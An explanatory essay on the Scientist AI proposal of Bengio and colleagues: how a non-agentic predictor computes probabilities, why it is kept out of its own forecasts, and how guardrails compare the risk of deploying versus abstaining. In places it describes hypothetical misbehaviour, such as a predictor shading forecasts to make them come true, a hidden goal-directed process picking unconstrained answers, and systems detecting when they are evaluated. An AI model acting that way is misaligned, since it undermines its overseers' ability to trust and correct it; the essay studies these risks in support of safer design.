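# Asking a non-agentic world model to assess its own reliability and safety

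## The Scientist AI proposal and the rule that leaves the system out of its own predictions

A non-agentic world model is an AI system built only to estimate how probable statements about the world are. Given the statement "it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", it returns a number, perhaps 0.05, and does nothing else. The best-known design of this kind is the Scientist AI, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors proposed in 2025 as an alternative to AI agents, which plan and act in pursuit of goals. Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, in June of that year to build it, and Canada and Germany are now putting C$300 million into the effort, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. Nobody has yet built a Scientist AI at full scale, and LawZero describes its experiments as under way, so claims about what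 the system does currently describe only its design.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that humans risk losing control of an AI system only if it combines intelligence with affordances (ways of acting on the world) and goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others). They therefore want Scientist AI to keep the intelligence, limit its affordances to issuing probabilities, and have no goals.

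### From data to a probability

The calculation begins with a prior, P_0, which gives every candidate theory of the world a weight before any data arrive. A theory is a set of statements about what causes what. Bengio and colleagues want the prior to favour short theories by halving the weight for each extra bit of description, so a theory ten bits longer than another starts with 1/1024 of the other's weight.

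Then come the data, n items of them. Bayes' rule multiplies each theory's prior weight by its likelihood, which is the probability the theory gave to the data that in fact turned up:

weight of theory T after the data ∝ 2^(−length of T in bits) × P(data | T)

These new weights are the posterior over theories. To get the probability of a statement y in a context x, an ideal reasoner asks every theory for its own answer and averages the answers by weight:

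P_n(y | x) = Σ_T P_n(T | x) × P_n(y | x, T)

P_n, the posterior target, is the set of probabilities that an ideal Bayesian reasoner would hold given this prior and these n items of data. Averaging over theories matters for safety. Suppose two theories fit the data equally well, but some action has an 80% chance of causing harm under one and no chance under the other. The average is 40%, high enough to stop most people from taking the action. Ordinary training methods may instead settle on the theory that predicts no harm, since both score equally well.

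No computer can evaluate that sum over all possible theories, so a neural network has to learn to approximate the result. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, call this network the Predictor, or Q (in 2025 it was called the "inference machine"). They require a training objective with a minimum of zero, reached only when Q matches P_n on every query, so that more computing power should bring Q closer to one definite answer. A second component, the Explainer, proposes intermediate statements that might bear on a question. Q then assigns a probability to each and averages over the results. *Latent Coherence* (2026) points out that a well-trained Predictor should give the same probability this way as when it answers directly, since P(X) = Σ_z P(z) P(X | z) by the law of total probability.

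Q can therefore go wrong in two ways. P_n itself may be mistaken because the data are thin or the prior is bad, in which case even a perfect copy of P_n would be mistaken. Q may also fail to match P_n because training stopped too early. More computing power helps only with the second problem.

A predictor is calibrated when its stated probabilities match frequencies, so that about 70% of the statements it puts at 70% are true. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, so a single answer can't show whether a predictor is calibrated. In the 2026 paper, an "honest" Predictor can still be wrong, but it is calibrated, fair and non-strategic, and its outputs depend on the prior, the class of models and the data, never on the answer's effects.

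### "X is true" and "someone said X"

Most of the available data are text, and text records what people chose to say. A language model trained to continue such text learns false claims along with true ones, and it also learns how people flatter and mislead each other. In *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's overview for non-specialists, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with the sentence "the Earth is flat". A model trained on it in the usual way would assert that the Earth is flat, and each further repetition would make the error harder to correct.

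Their remedy is to rewrite the data before training. "The Earth is flat" becomes "this source stated, on this date, that the Earth is flat". This kind of record, called a communication act, is true as long as the source made the claim, whether or not the claim itself is true. In the training data, only direct measurements, the results of executed computations and proven statements take the factual form, plain "X". Everything else is written as a communication act by default.

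A Scientist AI treats the truth of a claim as a hidden variable, one possible cause of someone making the claim. Whenever a query involves a communication act that asserts X, the Explainer must include "X is true" among the candidate explanations, so that Q has to assign it a probability. Users then ask about the fact itself, as in "Is this bridge safe?" This is a different query from "Would an engineer call this bridge safe?" and can get a different probability.

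How well this will work is uncertain. The 2026 paper sets out what the rewriting step must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it. The paper also assumes that the factual form will keep its intended meaning in fields where nearly all the evidence is hearsay. It defends this assumption on the grounds that one hidden fact can explain many people's remarks more compactly than a separate story for each remark, and it says that any concrete implementation should test the assumption empirically.

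### Training without a stake in the outcome

Even with accurate data, a predictor might learn to influence the events it predicts. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil and also forecasts Brazil's results. He can guarantee an accurate forecast by predicting defeat and throwing the game. Training that rewarded a Predictor when its released forecasts came true would favour similar behaviour.

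Consequence invariance requires that training never reward, penalise, rank or select a Predictor for what its deployed answers bring about. That excludes reinforcement learning on real-world outcomes. It also excludes comparing several saved versions of a model in use and keeping the one whose forecasts came out best, which many engineers would do without hesitation. Developers may still train a Predictor on questions *about* consequences, and they may add outcomes they observe later to the dataset for a fresh training run.

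The 2026 paper also gives a mathematical definition. It uses relabellings of the future that leave the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails in every future fair coin toss. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats any Predictor and its relabelled version alike. An objective that favoured heads would fail this test because it would favour one version over the other. Bengio and colleagues concede that the property is difficult to certify from a system's outward behaviour, and they leave the exact relation between the formal condition and the plain-language one to future work.

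After training, a guardrail estimates the harm an output or action would cause and blocks it if the estimate is above a threshold. In LawZero's toy case, a user asks whether a certain procedure would yield at least five grams of a deadly toxin. Q estimates the probability at 55%. The guardrail, which runs on the same Predictor, estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure leads to harm, so the user receives a symbol meaning "no prediction". The deployed output therefore differs from the estimate Q computed. The surrounding code that decides what to release is called the Scaffold.

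### The rule of 2025: leave the system out

Researchers have long worried about question-answering machines, or "oracles", because people act on the answers. Suppose a widely trusted system forecasts whether a certain bank will fail this month. A published forecast of 90% might start a run on the bank and so prove about right, but a forecast of 2% might calm the depositors and also prove about right. Since both forecasts could be accurate, accuracy can't determine which one the system publishes, and whatever does determine it also influences whether the bank fails.

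In 2025 Bengio and colleagues proposed to deal with this by taking the system out of the world it describes. In the simplest form of the rule, the query does not refer to the AI. Where that is not entirely possible, the query should stipulate that the AI is sandboxed or otherwise cut off from its surroundings, and the system then gives probabilities for a hypothetical world in which it has no direct impact. For example, the query might stipulate that someone deletes the output at once, or that a fixed corrective step follows it. The paper's summary goes further and mentions a simulated world in which the Scientist AI does not exist.

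One reason for the rule is to avoid self-fulfilling forecasts. If nobody will ever read the answer, the bank's chance of failing doesn't depend on it, so the system gains nothing by shading the figure. The other reason is to limit situational awareness, a system's grasp of what it is and where it stands. The 2025 design already gives the system no memory between queries, and identical inputs give identical outputs. But if training had accidentally produced a hidden agent inside the network, that agent might infer its circumstances from the wording of the question. Leaving the AI out of the question removes some of the clues.

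Even in the 2025 proposal, the rule that the system ignore its own influence when making a prediction was one of several precautions. The proposal says that predictions "can be made" in such a setting, but warns of a problem when the stipulated scenario flatly contradicts the training data. A conditional probability is a ratio, and in that case the ratio becomes zero over zero. Any number then satisfies the training objective, so the system's answer is no longer constrained, which the rule was meant to prevent. To manage that risk, the proposal suggests using a second instance of the same model to assess whether showing people the first one's answer might do harm. The second instance has to consider the influence that the first had to ignore, so the rule applied to the forecast but not to the system as a whole.

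### What changed in 2026

Leaving the system out can make its predictions less accurate. The probability that the bank fails if nobody hears the forecast is the wrong figure to give depositors, who may act on it. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that an estimator ignoring its own effect on events "risks systematic error". The training they describe includes this effect explicitly by asking "how probable would Y be if you were to output q?" for many values of q. They add that getting accurate answers to such questions is still an open problem.

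The main 2026 paper makes this idea a requirement. Q must learn to predict the consequences of releasing a given answer, with the release treated as an intervention set from outside, written do(...). Training must not use any information about those consequences as a reward. If several answers would each be self-consistent, as in the bank case, the Scaffold, not Q, must choose among them by explicit criteria that people can audit. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026), which interprets the design from outside, also stresses this division of roles between Q and the Scaffold.

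In this version, the way the Predictor is trained is meant to make it safe. Its authors still credit the older idea of disconnecting an oracle from its effects, but they describe their own approach as more fundamental because they "train the AI within the box", which makes it unlikely to develop preferences. They keep the ban on memory between queries. They also prove an upper bound on the probability that training yields a dangerous Predictor. The bound is small only under assumptions that they argue for but have not established for specific scenarios.

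Bengio's public account of the project changed in the same period. In an interview recorded in April 2026, he told Wiblin that he had concentrated on non-agentic predictors in his presentations and could have communicated the idea better. He said the next step after the guardrail is an agent that uses the honest predictor to estimate how likely each action is to achieve the user's goal and a safety goal. It is hard to see how such a system could leave itself out of its forecasts, since it has to predict the effects of its own actions.

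A person who asks a Scientist AI about itself needs to know which version of the proposal it follows, because the 2025 version has the option of leaving the system out of its own predictions. A question to that version may therefore be about a world where the system does nothing, whereas the 2026 Predictor is supposed to predict the effects of its answers in the actual world.

### Two questions its users will ask

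Because of its intended role, the Scientist AI will face questions about its own character, which a weather model seldom does. Its designers want it to judge whether the actions of untrusted AI agents are safe enough to allow, and later to help researchers build superintelligent systems safely. Fornasiere and colleagues hope for a "trustworthy anchor" in a world of increasingly autonomous AI. *AI Safety* (2026) also gives the Predictor a supervisory role over other systems, but recommends partly independent controls alongside it.

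An engineer's coding agent might propose a software patch that the guardrail gives a 0.3% risk of causing serious damage. The engineer has to decide whether to believe that estimate, and the easiest way to check is to ask the same system. The 2025 paper partly supports this approach, since it proposes training the Scientist AI to learn how much to trust its own outputs. A government deciding whether to have such a system monitor thousands of agents has more at stake, and the system under review may be the most capable forecaster the government could consult.

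When the engineer asks "is this answer trustworthy?", the answer depends on how closely a number from Q matches P_n and the facts. The government's question, "would deploying this system raise the risk of catastrophe?", is about an event the system itself might cause. A query that stipulates that the system has no influence excludes that possible cause from the calculation.

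## What a question about the system means when the system is left out

The engineer with the 0.3% estimate and the government with its thousands of agents could ask a guardrail at least four questions that sound alike but are about different variables. Some of those variables disappear under self-exclusion, which means having a system answer without reference to itself or as if its answers had no effect. The form of exclusion also matters. The 2025 proposal allows a hypothetical world that never contained the system, and a milder version in which the system runs but nobody receives its answers.

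| Question | Variable | If the system never existed | If its answers reach nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is 0.3% the right risk for this patch? | Whether the patch causes serious damage | Usually unchanged | Usually unchanged |
| How often does the guardrail pass a harmful patch? | The share of harmful patches it rates below the threshold | No ratings to count | Ratings exist, but nobody acts on them |
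| Does the system have hidden goals? | A property of the trained network | No network | Unchanged |
| Would using it to monitor thousands of agents cause a catastrophe? | The difference that deployment makes to the chance of catastrophe | No deployment | Zero by stipulation |

The question about a single answer survives because it usually collapses into the original question about the world. The answer "this patch is harmless" is correct exactly when the patch is harmless, so

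P(the answer "X" is correct) = P(X)

No single outcome makes a probability of 0.3% right or wrong, so the engineer may mean that the figure should match P_n, the ideal reasoner's probability. Bengio and colleagues (2026) point out that "P_n(damage | patch) is below 1%" is a definite mathematical claim once the prior and the data are fixed, even if nobody can observe the event. The claim doesn't refer to any AI system, so it keeps its meaning in any world. This works only if the question quotes the answer, because "Whatever the system said on Tuesday was right" refers to nothing in a world where no system answered on Tuesday. Even when the question keeps its meaning, the engineer gains little, since asking it again will probably produce 0.3% again.

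An error rate is a fraction, and without the system its numerator and denominator are both zero, so the rate is undefined. A Predictor asked for the rate may still return a plausible figure, such as 4%, because its training data include a lot about how often automated code reviewers miss things. That would be an estimate about other products, and a reader couldn't tell that from the figure alone. In the milder world, the guardrail rates patches but doesn't block any, and no attacker adapts to it, so its error rate there may differ from its error rate in use.

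Questions about hidden goals are hard to answer even when the system is included. Bengio and colleagues class the intentions, thoughts and beliefs of agents as unobservable, meaning that data can make claims about them more or less probable but generally can't settle them. When the system is left out, "the system has no hidden goals" is true only because there is no system to have them. The question about deployment can't be answered properly either, because that requires comparing a world with the deployment to a world without it, and leaving the system out removes the first.

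The errors introduced by excluding the system tend to sound reassuring to a reader who forgets that the query excluded it. Read literally, the answers describe a world in which the system makes no mistakes, has no hidden goals and causes no harm, because it doesn't exist there.

### What "this system" refers to

A second difficulty, which arises whether or not the system exists in the world under discussion, is that "this system" is an indexical. Like "I", "here" and "today", it refers to different things depending on who uses it and where. The Scientist AI works with statements that have a definite truth value. "Hello!" has none, so the 2026 paper adds context to turn it into a statement that does, "Yoshua uttered Hello!" "This system is reliable" seems to need the same treatment, since it is true of some systems and false of others. The Scaffold is the natural place to supply the referent,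 because it has a record of the model it is calling.

If a question about a system doesn't describe the system, a network trained on human text has to fill the gap from that text. In Šekrst's *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), an instruction-tuned model from the OLMo 2 family, asked to write its own diary, described a typical human day. When asked to write as a fictional AI, the same model produced AI-style content in 12 of 25 entries, so it could write that way but did not do so by default. Šekrst argues that a machine's statement can count as evidence about its inner states only if the statement is about the machine that produced it (the Reference Condition), which rules out a diary of a human day. The models in the study had at most 1.4 billion parameters, and Šekrst notes that nobody has checked whether a frontier assistant would do the same.

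A description can replace "this system" in a question, but it doesn't do everything the indexical does. The philosopher John Perry explained why in "The Problem of the Essential Indexical" (1979). Perry once noticed a trail of sugar on a supermarket floor and pushed his cart up one aisle and down the next, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail grew thicker with every lap, but Perry never caught up with anyone, and eventually he realised that the torn sack was in his own cart.

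Before that moment Perry already believed that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. That belief was true and about him, yet he acted on it by going round the counter again. He stopped and straightened the sack because he came to believe something he would have put as "I am making a mess". A better description of the shopper would not have removed the need for "I", since believing "John Perry is making a mess" would have stopped him only if he also believed "I am John Perry".

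David Lewis took the point further in the same year with a story about two gods. Each knows every fact about the world they live in. One sits on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other sits on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts, but neither knows which one he is. If the story is coherent, a complete description of the world can leave out the describer's place in it. A Scientist AI could then assign the right probability to every statement about a certain neural network without representing that it is that network.

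### Conditioning on a system that isn't there

Some questions fail because of the zero-over-zero ratio that the 2025 proposal warned of. In symbols:

P(Y | X) = P(X and Y) / P(X)

Let X be "this guardrail is in use at the firm" and Y be "it passes a harmful patch this year". If the model assigns X a probability of zero, it must also assign zero to "X and Y". The probability of Y given X, q, has to satisfy q × P(X) = P(X and Y), which becomes q × 0 = 0. Any probability satisfies this equation, including 1% and 99%.

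In 2025 Bengio and colleagues compared this to the rule in logic that anything follows from a contradiction. They worried mainly about safety. When training penalises no answer to a question, a hidden goal-directed process inside the network, if one existed, could choose the figure freely. This would be especially dangerous when the question is whether the system is safe.

A probability of exactly zero should be fairly rare. In the 2026 design, every candidate causal model of the world starts with a positive weight, so zeros come mostly from contradictions. One contradiction arises when a user stipulates that the system does not exist and then asks how reliable it is. Another arises when a query begins "suppose there is no such system" but the training data establish that the system exists. The second is less likely because the dataset is complete before training on it finishes, so it may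 record a laboratory's plans to build the network but can't record the finished network. A premise about what happens after training, such as "someone deletes the output at once", therefore has a good chance of being consistent with all the data.

Answers are also unreliable when the premise is very unlikely. Suppose P(X) is one in a billion and P(X and Y) is 0.2 in a billion, so the right answer is 20%. An error of half a billionth in the second number changes the answer to 70%, and no practical network is accurate to a billionth. Bengio and colleagues therefore suggest that a guardrail reject any query whose premise falls below a small probability threshold, especially if harm could result. Rejection is sensible for self-assessment, because "no prediction" is the honest reply to a question with no subject. But the system must detect that the premise is nearly impossible, and a user's phrasing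 can hide the premise. For example, "How often does this guardrail fail?" presupposes a guardrail without stating that one exists.

### Naming the system from outside

To fix this, the engineer treats the system as one object among others and asks about "the model with these weights, trained on this data" instead of asking "are you reliable?" The engineer identifies the weights by a checksum, which is a short code computed from a file and, in practice, unique to that file. The question then has a definite subject no matter who answers it, and the query no longer needs to stipulate that the subject is missing.

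The formal language in the 2026 paper includes names of this kind. For every query and every number n, it contains statements that spell out, bit by bit, the answer released by the Predictor trained on n records. A released answer can itself be the topic of a new query, whose released answer then also needs a name, which could make the definitions circular. Bengio and colleagues avoid this by building the language in levels. The bottom level contains ordinary statements, the next adds names for released answers to queries about ordinary statements, and so on without end.

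Having names also forces the user to say which object they mean. The paper distinguishes the trained Predictor, the answers that users receive, and the policy that combines the Predictor with a guardrail. In the toxin example, Q's estimate was 55% and the user received "no prediction". A question about how accurate "the system" was can't be answered until someone specifies whether it refers to the estimate or the response.

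"The model trained on this data" is still too loose a description. Training starts from random settings, so a single dataset might yield any of a range of Predictors, and the description fits all of them. The safety theorem in the 2026 paper is about this whole range, which may include dangerous Predictors. The weights identify a single Predictor, but the training data were complete before those weights existed and so contain nothing about them. Unless the query supplies further evidence, such as test results, an answer about that Predictor can only reflect what this sort of training tends to produce.

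Supplying that evidence changes the four questions. "Of these 2,000 patches, how many harmful ones does the network with this checksum rate below 1%?" now has a definite answer, and anyone with the file and the true outcomes can find it by running the network, without asking the network to assess itself. The question about hidden goals now refers to a specific network, but the answer is as unobservable as before. The question about deployment is now about what happens if a particular organisation uses a particular file for a particular purpose, which is at least a question about an event.

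### If the system can't tell that the description fits

Perry's shopper kept spilling sugar because he didn't recognise that he was the one making the mess. Thinking "I am making the mess" led him to straighten the sack. A Predictor only issues probabilities, so it doesn't need most of what the "I" did for the shopper. Its probability for a claim about the network with a given checksum can be correct whether or not anything inside that network connects the checksum with itself.

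Two losses remain when a system can't recognise a description of itself. If a user asks what the described network would return for a certain patch, a system that recognised the description might simply work out its own estimate and report it, while one that didn't would have to predict the network's behaviour from outside, as it would for any other network. (Whether models have usable inside information of this sort is an empirical question.) The more troubling loss is that a system that treats the described network as a separate forecaster may count the match between their estimates as evidence of accuracy. Agreement between independent forecasters would be such evidence, but these estimates always match because they come from the same system.

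*The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, an earlier proposal presented as preliminary brainstorming, describes an oracle whose model of the world contains no concept of "me". It claims that such a system would be safe and that known methods could plausibly lead to it. One reply grants that such an oracle would probably be safe but denies that anybody knows how to build one. The oracle would have to model the world in detail and still miss even obvious causal links between that world and its own processing.

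The reply is persuasive for powerful systems. A good world model will include the laboratory, the training method, the date at which the data end and the style of question that users put. Descriptions make the match even easier, because a query that lists the system's checksum, training set and employer contains the clues that the 2025 rule was meant to keep from a hidden agent. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that existing AI systems can detect when someone is evaluating them. Describing the system in the query therefore works against one of the reasons for leaving it out.

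The formal design partly answers this question, though it isn't presented as an answer. Every statement in the language describes the world from no particular position, so the language doesn't include "I am the network with this checksum", and P_n gives it no probability. In this way P_n resembles one of Lewis's gods. But Q only approximates P_n, and the 2026 paper says that the network's internal representations could contain beliefs that no statement in the language expresses. Self-recognition is an obvious candidate for such a belief.

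Excluding the system from a question can still work as a hypothetical after the system recognizes itself, but it can't keep the system ignorant of its circumstances once the system can work them out. A guest can estimate how a party would have gone without her, and a Predictor that can identify itself can likewise compute what would happen if a certain network released nothing. The hypothetical requires a system that answers the question as asked and has no reason to distort the figure. Those properties have to come from training, which the 2026 paper emphasizes.

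### A slightly different world

Critics of the 2025 rule object that it yields predictions about the wrong world. Part of their complaint is that such a forecast misses its own effects, as in the bank case. But they also object that the system affects the world in ways unrelated to its answers. It uses electricity and chips, and it takes up the time of researchers who would otherwise be doing something else. Without it, the economy and the weather would be slightly different.

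For most questions, leaving the system out makes little practical difference. Removing a data centre from the world might well change whether it rains in Montreal on 1 January 2030, since small disturbances grow in the atmosphere. But nobody can tell whether removing it would make rain more or less likely, so the probability stays at about 5%. Whether a proof is valid doesn't depend on the data centre.

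The gap widens as the system becomes more influential. If thousands of firms install the same guardrail and attackers learn to write malicious patches that it rates as harmless, a patch with that profile becomes more suspicious than it would be without the guardrail. The 0.3% might be a fair estimate for a world without the guardrail but too low for the engineer's world. So even the question about a single answer, the most reliable of the four, can get a wrong answer if the system is popular enough.

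The way the system is left out also affects the answer. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023), a study of how to use predictive AI safely, stresses that conditioning on a fact also changes what a model infers about the past. If the premise is that someone digs up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure was very likely there yesterday. Similarly, if a system's data describe a well-funded laboratory building a Scientist AI, and the premise is "no Scientist AI exists in 2030", the system would infer possible causes for the absence, such as a loss of funding, a government ban or a war. Its forecast for a bank in 2030 would then partly reflect those causes, even though the user wanted to change only whether the AI existed.

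Hubinger and colleagues take language models to predict only what they could observe, and they identify a further limit of such models. Users can condition them on observations but not on facts. If a prompt states that the AI is cut off from the world, the model treats the prompt as text that somebody wrote, and the most likely explanation of that text may be, for example, that it comes from a short story. The factual form in the Scientist AI's data is supposed to let users stipulate the fact itself in a query.

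Bengio and colleagues anticipated the general worry in 2025, replying that a hypothetical query has to be consistent but need not reflect the actual world. This defends the answer as an answer to the hypothetical, but it gives the bank's depositors no reason to rely on the figure.

The 2026 paper has a better reply that meets most of the objection, although it is aimed at self-fulfilling forecasts and not at these critics. It keeps the system in the world and uses do(...) to set one of the system's released answers, which changes the probabilities of later events but not beliefs about the past. A query can also set the answer to silence. This doesn't lead the model to invent a war or a ban to explain the silence, and the chips and the researchers stay where they are.

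It also leaves the Predictor with a hard forecasting task. Its released answers cannot have influenced the dataset it learned from, so it has to predict their effects from other cases. Bengio and colleagues require every future variable to share a causal mechanism with some past one, and they suggest adding small artificial cases of self-affecting forecasts to the training data. Opinion polls and central bank announcements are natural cases. No one knows how far these carry over to a forecaster that most of a country's institutions consult. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that queries containing do(...) lie outside their language as currently defined, and they leave a rigorous treatment to later work.

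## Asking whether deploying the system would raise the risk of catastrophe

Suppose the chance of a catastrophe over the next ten years is 2.0% if the government doesn't use the system and 3.5% if it uses the system to monitor thousands of AI agents. These numbers are invented, and they represent P_n, the ideal reasoner's probabilities, so the example ignores approximation errors for now. The extra 1.5 percentage points might come from attackers who study what the monitor lets through, or from ministries that dismiss their human reviewers once it is running.

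An official who follows the 2025 rule asks for both risks and stipulates that the system's outputs have no influence on the world. Without the system, the answer is 2.0%. With it, the query describes a machine that runs in a data centre while attackers learn nothing from it and the reviewers keep their jobs, so the answer is 2.0% again:

added risk = P(catastrophe | system in use, no influence) − P(catastrophe | no system) = 2.0% − 2.0% = 0

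The zero comes from the stipulation, so the official would have got the same answer if the real risk with the system had been 35%, or if the system had been an excellent monitor that cut the risk to 0.5%. Copying "estimated added risk: none" into a briefing paper without the stipulation would mislead readers.

### Comparing two interventions

The 2026 design adds the influence back. It requires its designers to specify a harmful event, H, in advance. Bengio and colleagues consider choosing H a very difficult normative question that people must settle. One of their examples of H is the deployed system reducing people's ability to inspect, retrain or shut it down. Here, H is whatever the government defines as a catastrophe, with a date ten years away.

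They then compare two interventions. Under do(deploy), every query gets the answer that the Predictor and its guardrail together would release. Under do(abstain), every query gets "no prediction". (Both labels are shorthand for longer expressions.) In the example:

P(H | do(deploy)) = 3.5%

P(H | do(abstain)) = 2.0%

The do(...) matters because ordinary conditioning would treat the deployment as evidence about the circumstances that led to it. Suppose 3.5% is the average of two equally likely situations. In one, attackers are skilled and the risk with the system is 5.5%. In the other, they are clumsy and it is 1.5%. If governments mostly deploy such monitors when attackers are clumsy, learning that a government has deployed one moves the estimate towards 1.5%. That is a fair forecast for an outsider, but the drop comes from when governments choose to deploy rather than from the system's effect.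 An official who is still deciding whether to deploy, and has no more information than the Predictor, needs the 3.5% figure.

Bengio and colleagues measure the gap in log-odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. The excess log-odds of harm are the log-odds with deployment minus the log-odds without it:

ln(0.035/0.965) − ln(0.020/0.980) ≈ −3.317 + 3.892 ≈ 0.575

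Deployment therefore multiplies the odds of a catastrophe by about 1.78. The designers compare the 0.575 with a limit, A_safe, which they must choose themselves. The system fails if the limit is 0.5 and passes if it is 0.6.

Log-odds suit rare disasters because they pick up proportional changes in small risks. Rises from 2% to 3.5% and from 0.1% to 1.6% are both 1.5 percentage points, but the excess, or increase in log-odds, is 0.575 for the first and 2.79 for the second. However, an excess of 0.575 also takes a background risk of 20% to about 31%, so a limit that looks strict when background risk is low allows a much larger absolute increase when it is high. To keep the log-odds finite, Bengio and colleagues also replace any probability below some small value with that value. If they set it at 0.1%, a deployment that raised the risk from 0.001% to 0.05% would show no excess, even though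 that increase matters for a large enough catastrophe.

### One answer and a whole deployment

The guardrail makes a similar comparison each time it checks an answer. LawZero explains that the guardrail estimates the chance of harm if the answer goes out and the chance of the same harm if it doesn't. The 30% in the toxin example was only the first of these estimates. The guardrail blocks the answer if the first estimate exceeds the second by at least α, a separate threshold.

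A deployment can be unsafe even if every answer passes. Suppose α is 0.01 and the monitor releases 1,000 answers, each of which adds 0.001 to the log-odds of a catastrophe. Every answer passes easily, but if the additions simply sum, the total is 1.0, which takes a 2.0% risk to about 5.3%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that acceptable releases could combine in this way. They say that the designers of a concrete deployment must establish how the small changes relate to the total before they can divide a risk budget among the releases. So the government has to ask about the deployment as a whole, because it can't get its answer from the guardrail's record of approvals.

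The baseline also needs care, because the example has so far treated abstaining as equivalent to not having the system. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding a prediction is the cautious option because nothing happens when the system is silent, and they note that cases where silence carries risk need a separate analysis.

Monitoring agents may well be one of those cases. If an agent's action goes ahead whenever the monitor returns "no prediction", do(abstain) describes thousands of unmonitored agents. If the action is blocked instead, do(abstain) describes thousands of agents that can do nothing, which is probably very safe but isn't an option the government is considering. The government's real alternative may be human review or a simpler monitor. The official should name that alternative in the query, because the verdict can depend on it. For example, if unmonitored agents carried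 a 5% risk, the same system would seem to improve safety.

### Learning what a different answer would have caused

To compare interventions, the Predictor has to learn what effects its answers have. Fornasiere and colleagues propose teaching it this by training it to estimate how likely an event would be "if you were to output q". The trainers supply q, so training gives the network no incentive to favour a forecast whose consequences are easy to predict.

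It is easy to see why they call accurate answers to this question an open problem. If the government hears 3.5% and cancels, nobody finds out what would have followed a report of 2.0%. In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research lists the same difficulty among his open questions, since only the report that someone actually makes is ever followed by an outcome. (Whether any useful evidence about catastrophes exists is a further problem.)

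Small errors in the two risk estimates can change whether the system passes. Suppose the true values are 3.5% and 2.0%, which give an excess of 0.575, and each estimate could be off by half a percentage point. The Predictor might then return 3.0% and 2.5%, for an excess of 0.19, or 4.0% and 1.5%, for an excess of 1.01. With a limit of 0.5, the first pair would pass and the second would fail. Errors in the same direction distort the excess less. If both estimates are half a point too high, the excess is 0.49, and if both are too low, it is 0.71. Errors might go in the same direction when the same network produces both estimates, but nobody has shown that they would. Bengio and colleagues suggest, as future work, that developers estimate the error in the predicted deployment risk and make the guardrail's threshold more conservative to account for it.

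### When the answer changes the decision

The officials will presumably act on the answer they get. Suppose they announce that they will cancel the deployment if the reported overall risk is 3% or more and go ahead otherwise, then ask, "What is the probability of a catastrophe in the next ten years?" The question doesn't mention the deployment, so the answer has to take their decision into account.

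If the system reports 3.5%, the officials cancel and the risk is 2.0%. If it reports 2.0%, they deploy and the risk is 3.5%. No other number would be accurate either, because the officials deploy if the number is below 3% and cancel otherwise. In the bank example, by contrast, two different forecasts could each come true.

Bengio and colleagues write the condition that fails as

q = Q(y | x, do(release q))

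The released number should equal the Predictor's estimate after accounting for the effect of releasing that number. As Heitzig recounts, economists proved in 1954 that such a public forecast exists if the public's reaction to it is continuous. The officials' reaction is not continuous, because a tiny change in the reported number around 3% flips their decision.

The model could again give a consistent answer if the officials reacted more gradually. Suppose they always deploy at a report of 2.5%, always cancel at 3.5%, and become steadily more likely to cancel in between. A report of 2.9% then gives a 40% chance of cancellation, and the overall risk is 0.6 × 3.5% + 0.4 × 2.0% = 2.9%. The forecast is accurate, but it averages the risks with and without the system, so an official can't tell from it which is lower.

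Under the firm 3% rule, the system still has to return a number. Bengio and colleagues suggest that when no consistent number exists, the Scaffold can release one that comes close to minimising the mismatch between the reported risk and the risk that results. A report of 2.99% leads to a risk of 3.5%, a mismatch of 0.51 percentage points. A report of 3.00% leads to a risk of 2.0%, a mismatch of 1 point. The fallback therefore favours a number just below the officials' limit, and they deploy the system based on a figure that understates the risk, even if the Predictor has no hidden goal.

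The guardrail might stop that release, depending on what the officials would do without an answer. If they would cancel the deployment, releasing the 2.99% figure raises the risk from 2.0% to 3.5%. That is an excess of 0.575, so a guardrail with a threshold below 0.575 withholds the figure. If they would deploy anyway, the risk is already 3.5%, so releasing the figure adds nothing and the guardrail allows it.

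### Asking about each option separately

The officials can avoid all this by changing the question. The overall risk depends on their own decision, which is the very thing they want help with. They should ask for the risk given do(deploy) and, separately, for the risk given do(no deployment). The first answer is 3.5% and the second is 2.0%, and neither depends on the report:

P(H | do(deploy), do(report r)) = 3.5% for every r

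If the officials read these answers and cancel, the risk they face is 2.0%. Cancelling doesn't falsify the 3.5% estimate, which applied only if they deployed the system. They also learn that deployment adds 1.5 percentage points to the risk, which they couldn't tell from the overall figure.

This works perfectly only if the report affects the risk solely through the decision. A published figure of 3.5% might also alarm the engineers, who add safeguards that cut the risk of deployment to 3.1%. A report of 3.1% would alarm them a little less, and the risk might then be 3.2%. This is a milder form of the earlier problem. Because small changes in the report change the engineers' response only slightly, some figure close to 3.2% would still be accurate after they reacted to it, and the remaining uncertainty is a few tenths of a percentage point. The officials can reduce it further by describing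 the safeguards in the query, for example "deploy, with a person reviewing every blocked action", so that the report has less influence on them.

### Reporting a set of probabilities

Many questions don't have a single decision that the user can fix in this way. For example, thousands of depositors decide separately whether to leave their money in a bank. Heitzig objects to the 2025 approach in such cases because it assumes "I never learn this answer". That assumption is false once someone has read the answer, and the person asking knew beforehand that they would read it.

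The objection is sound for the bank and for the government's question about overall risk. If the officials would deploy without hearing an answer, the answer that assumes nobody reads it is 3.5%, which stops being true once they read it and cancel. The objection is much weaker against the question about the risk given do(deploy), because reading the answer changes that figure little or not at all.

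Heitzig accepts that forecasts will influence people, since that is why people consult an oracle. He worries that when several forecasts are self-consistent, a capable system could choose among them to favour some outcomes. He proposes that the oracle instead report a set of probabilities that a rule fixes in advance.

Let f(C) be the probability of the event after the oracle reports the set C. A reader might take only part of the report seriously, so Heitzig requires C to contain exactly the probabilities that can result when a reader adopts some part of it and acts on that part:

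C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }

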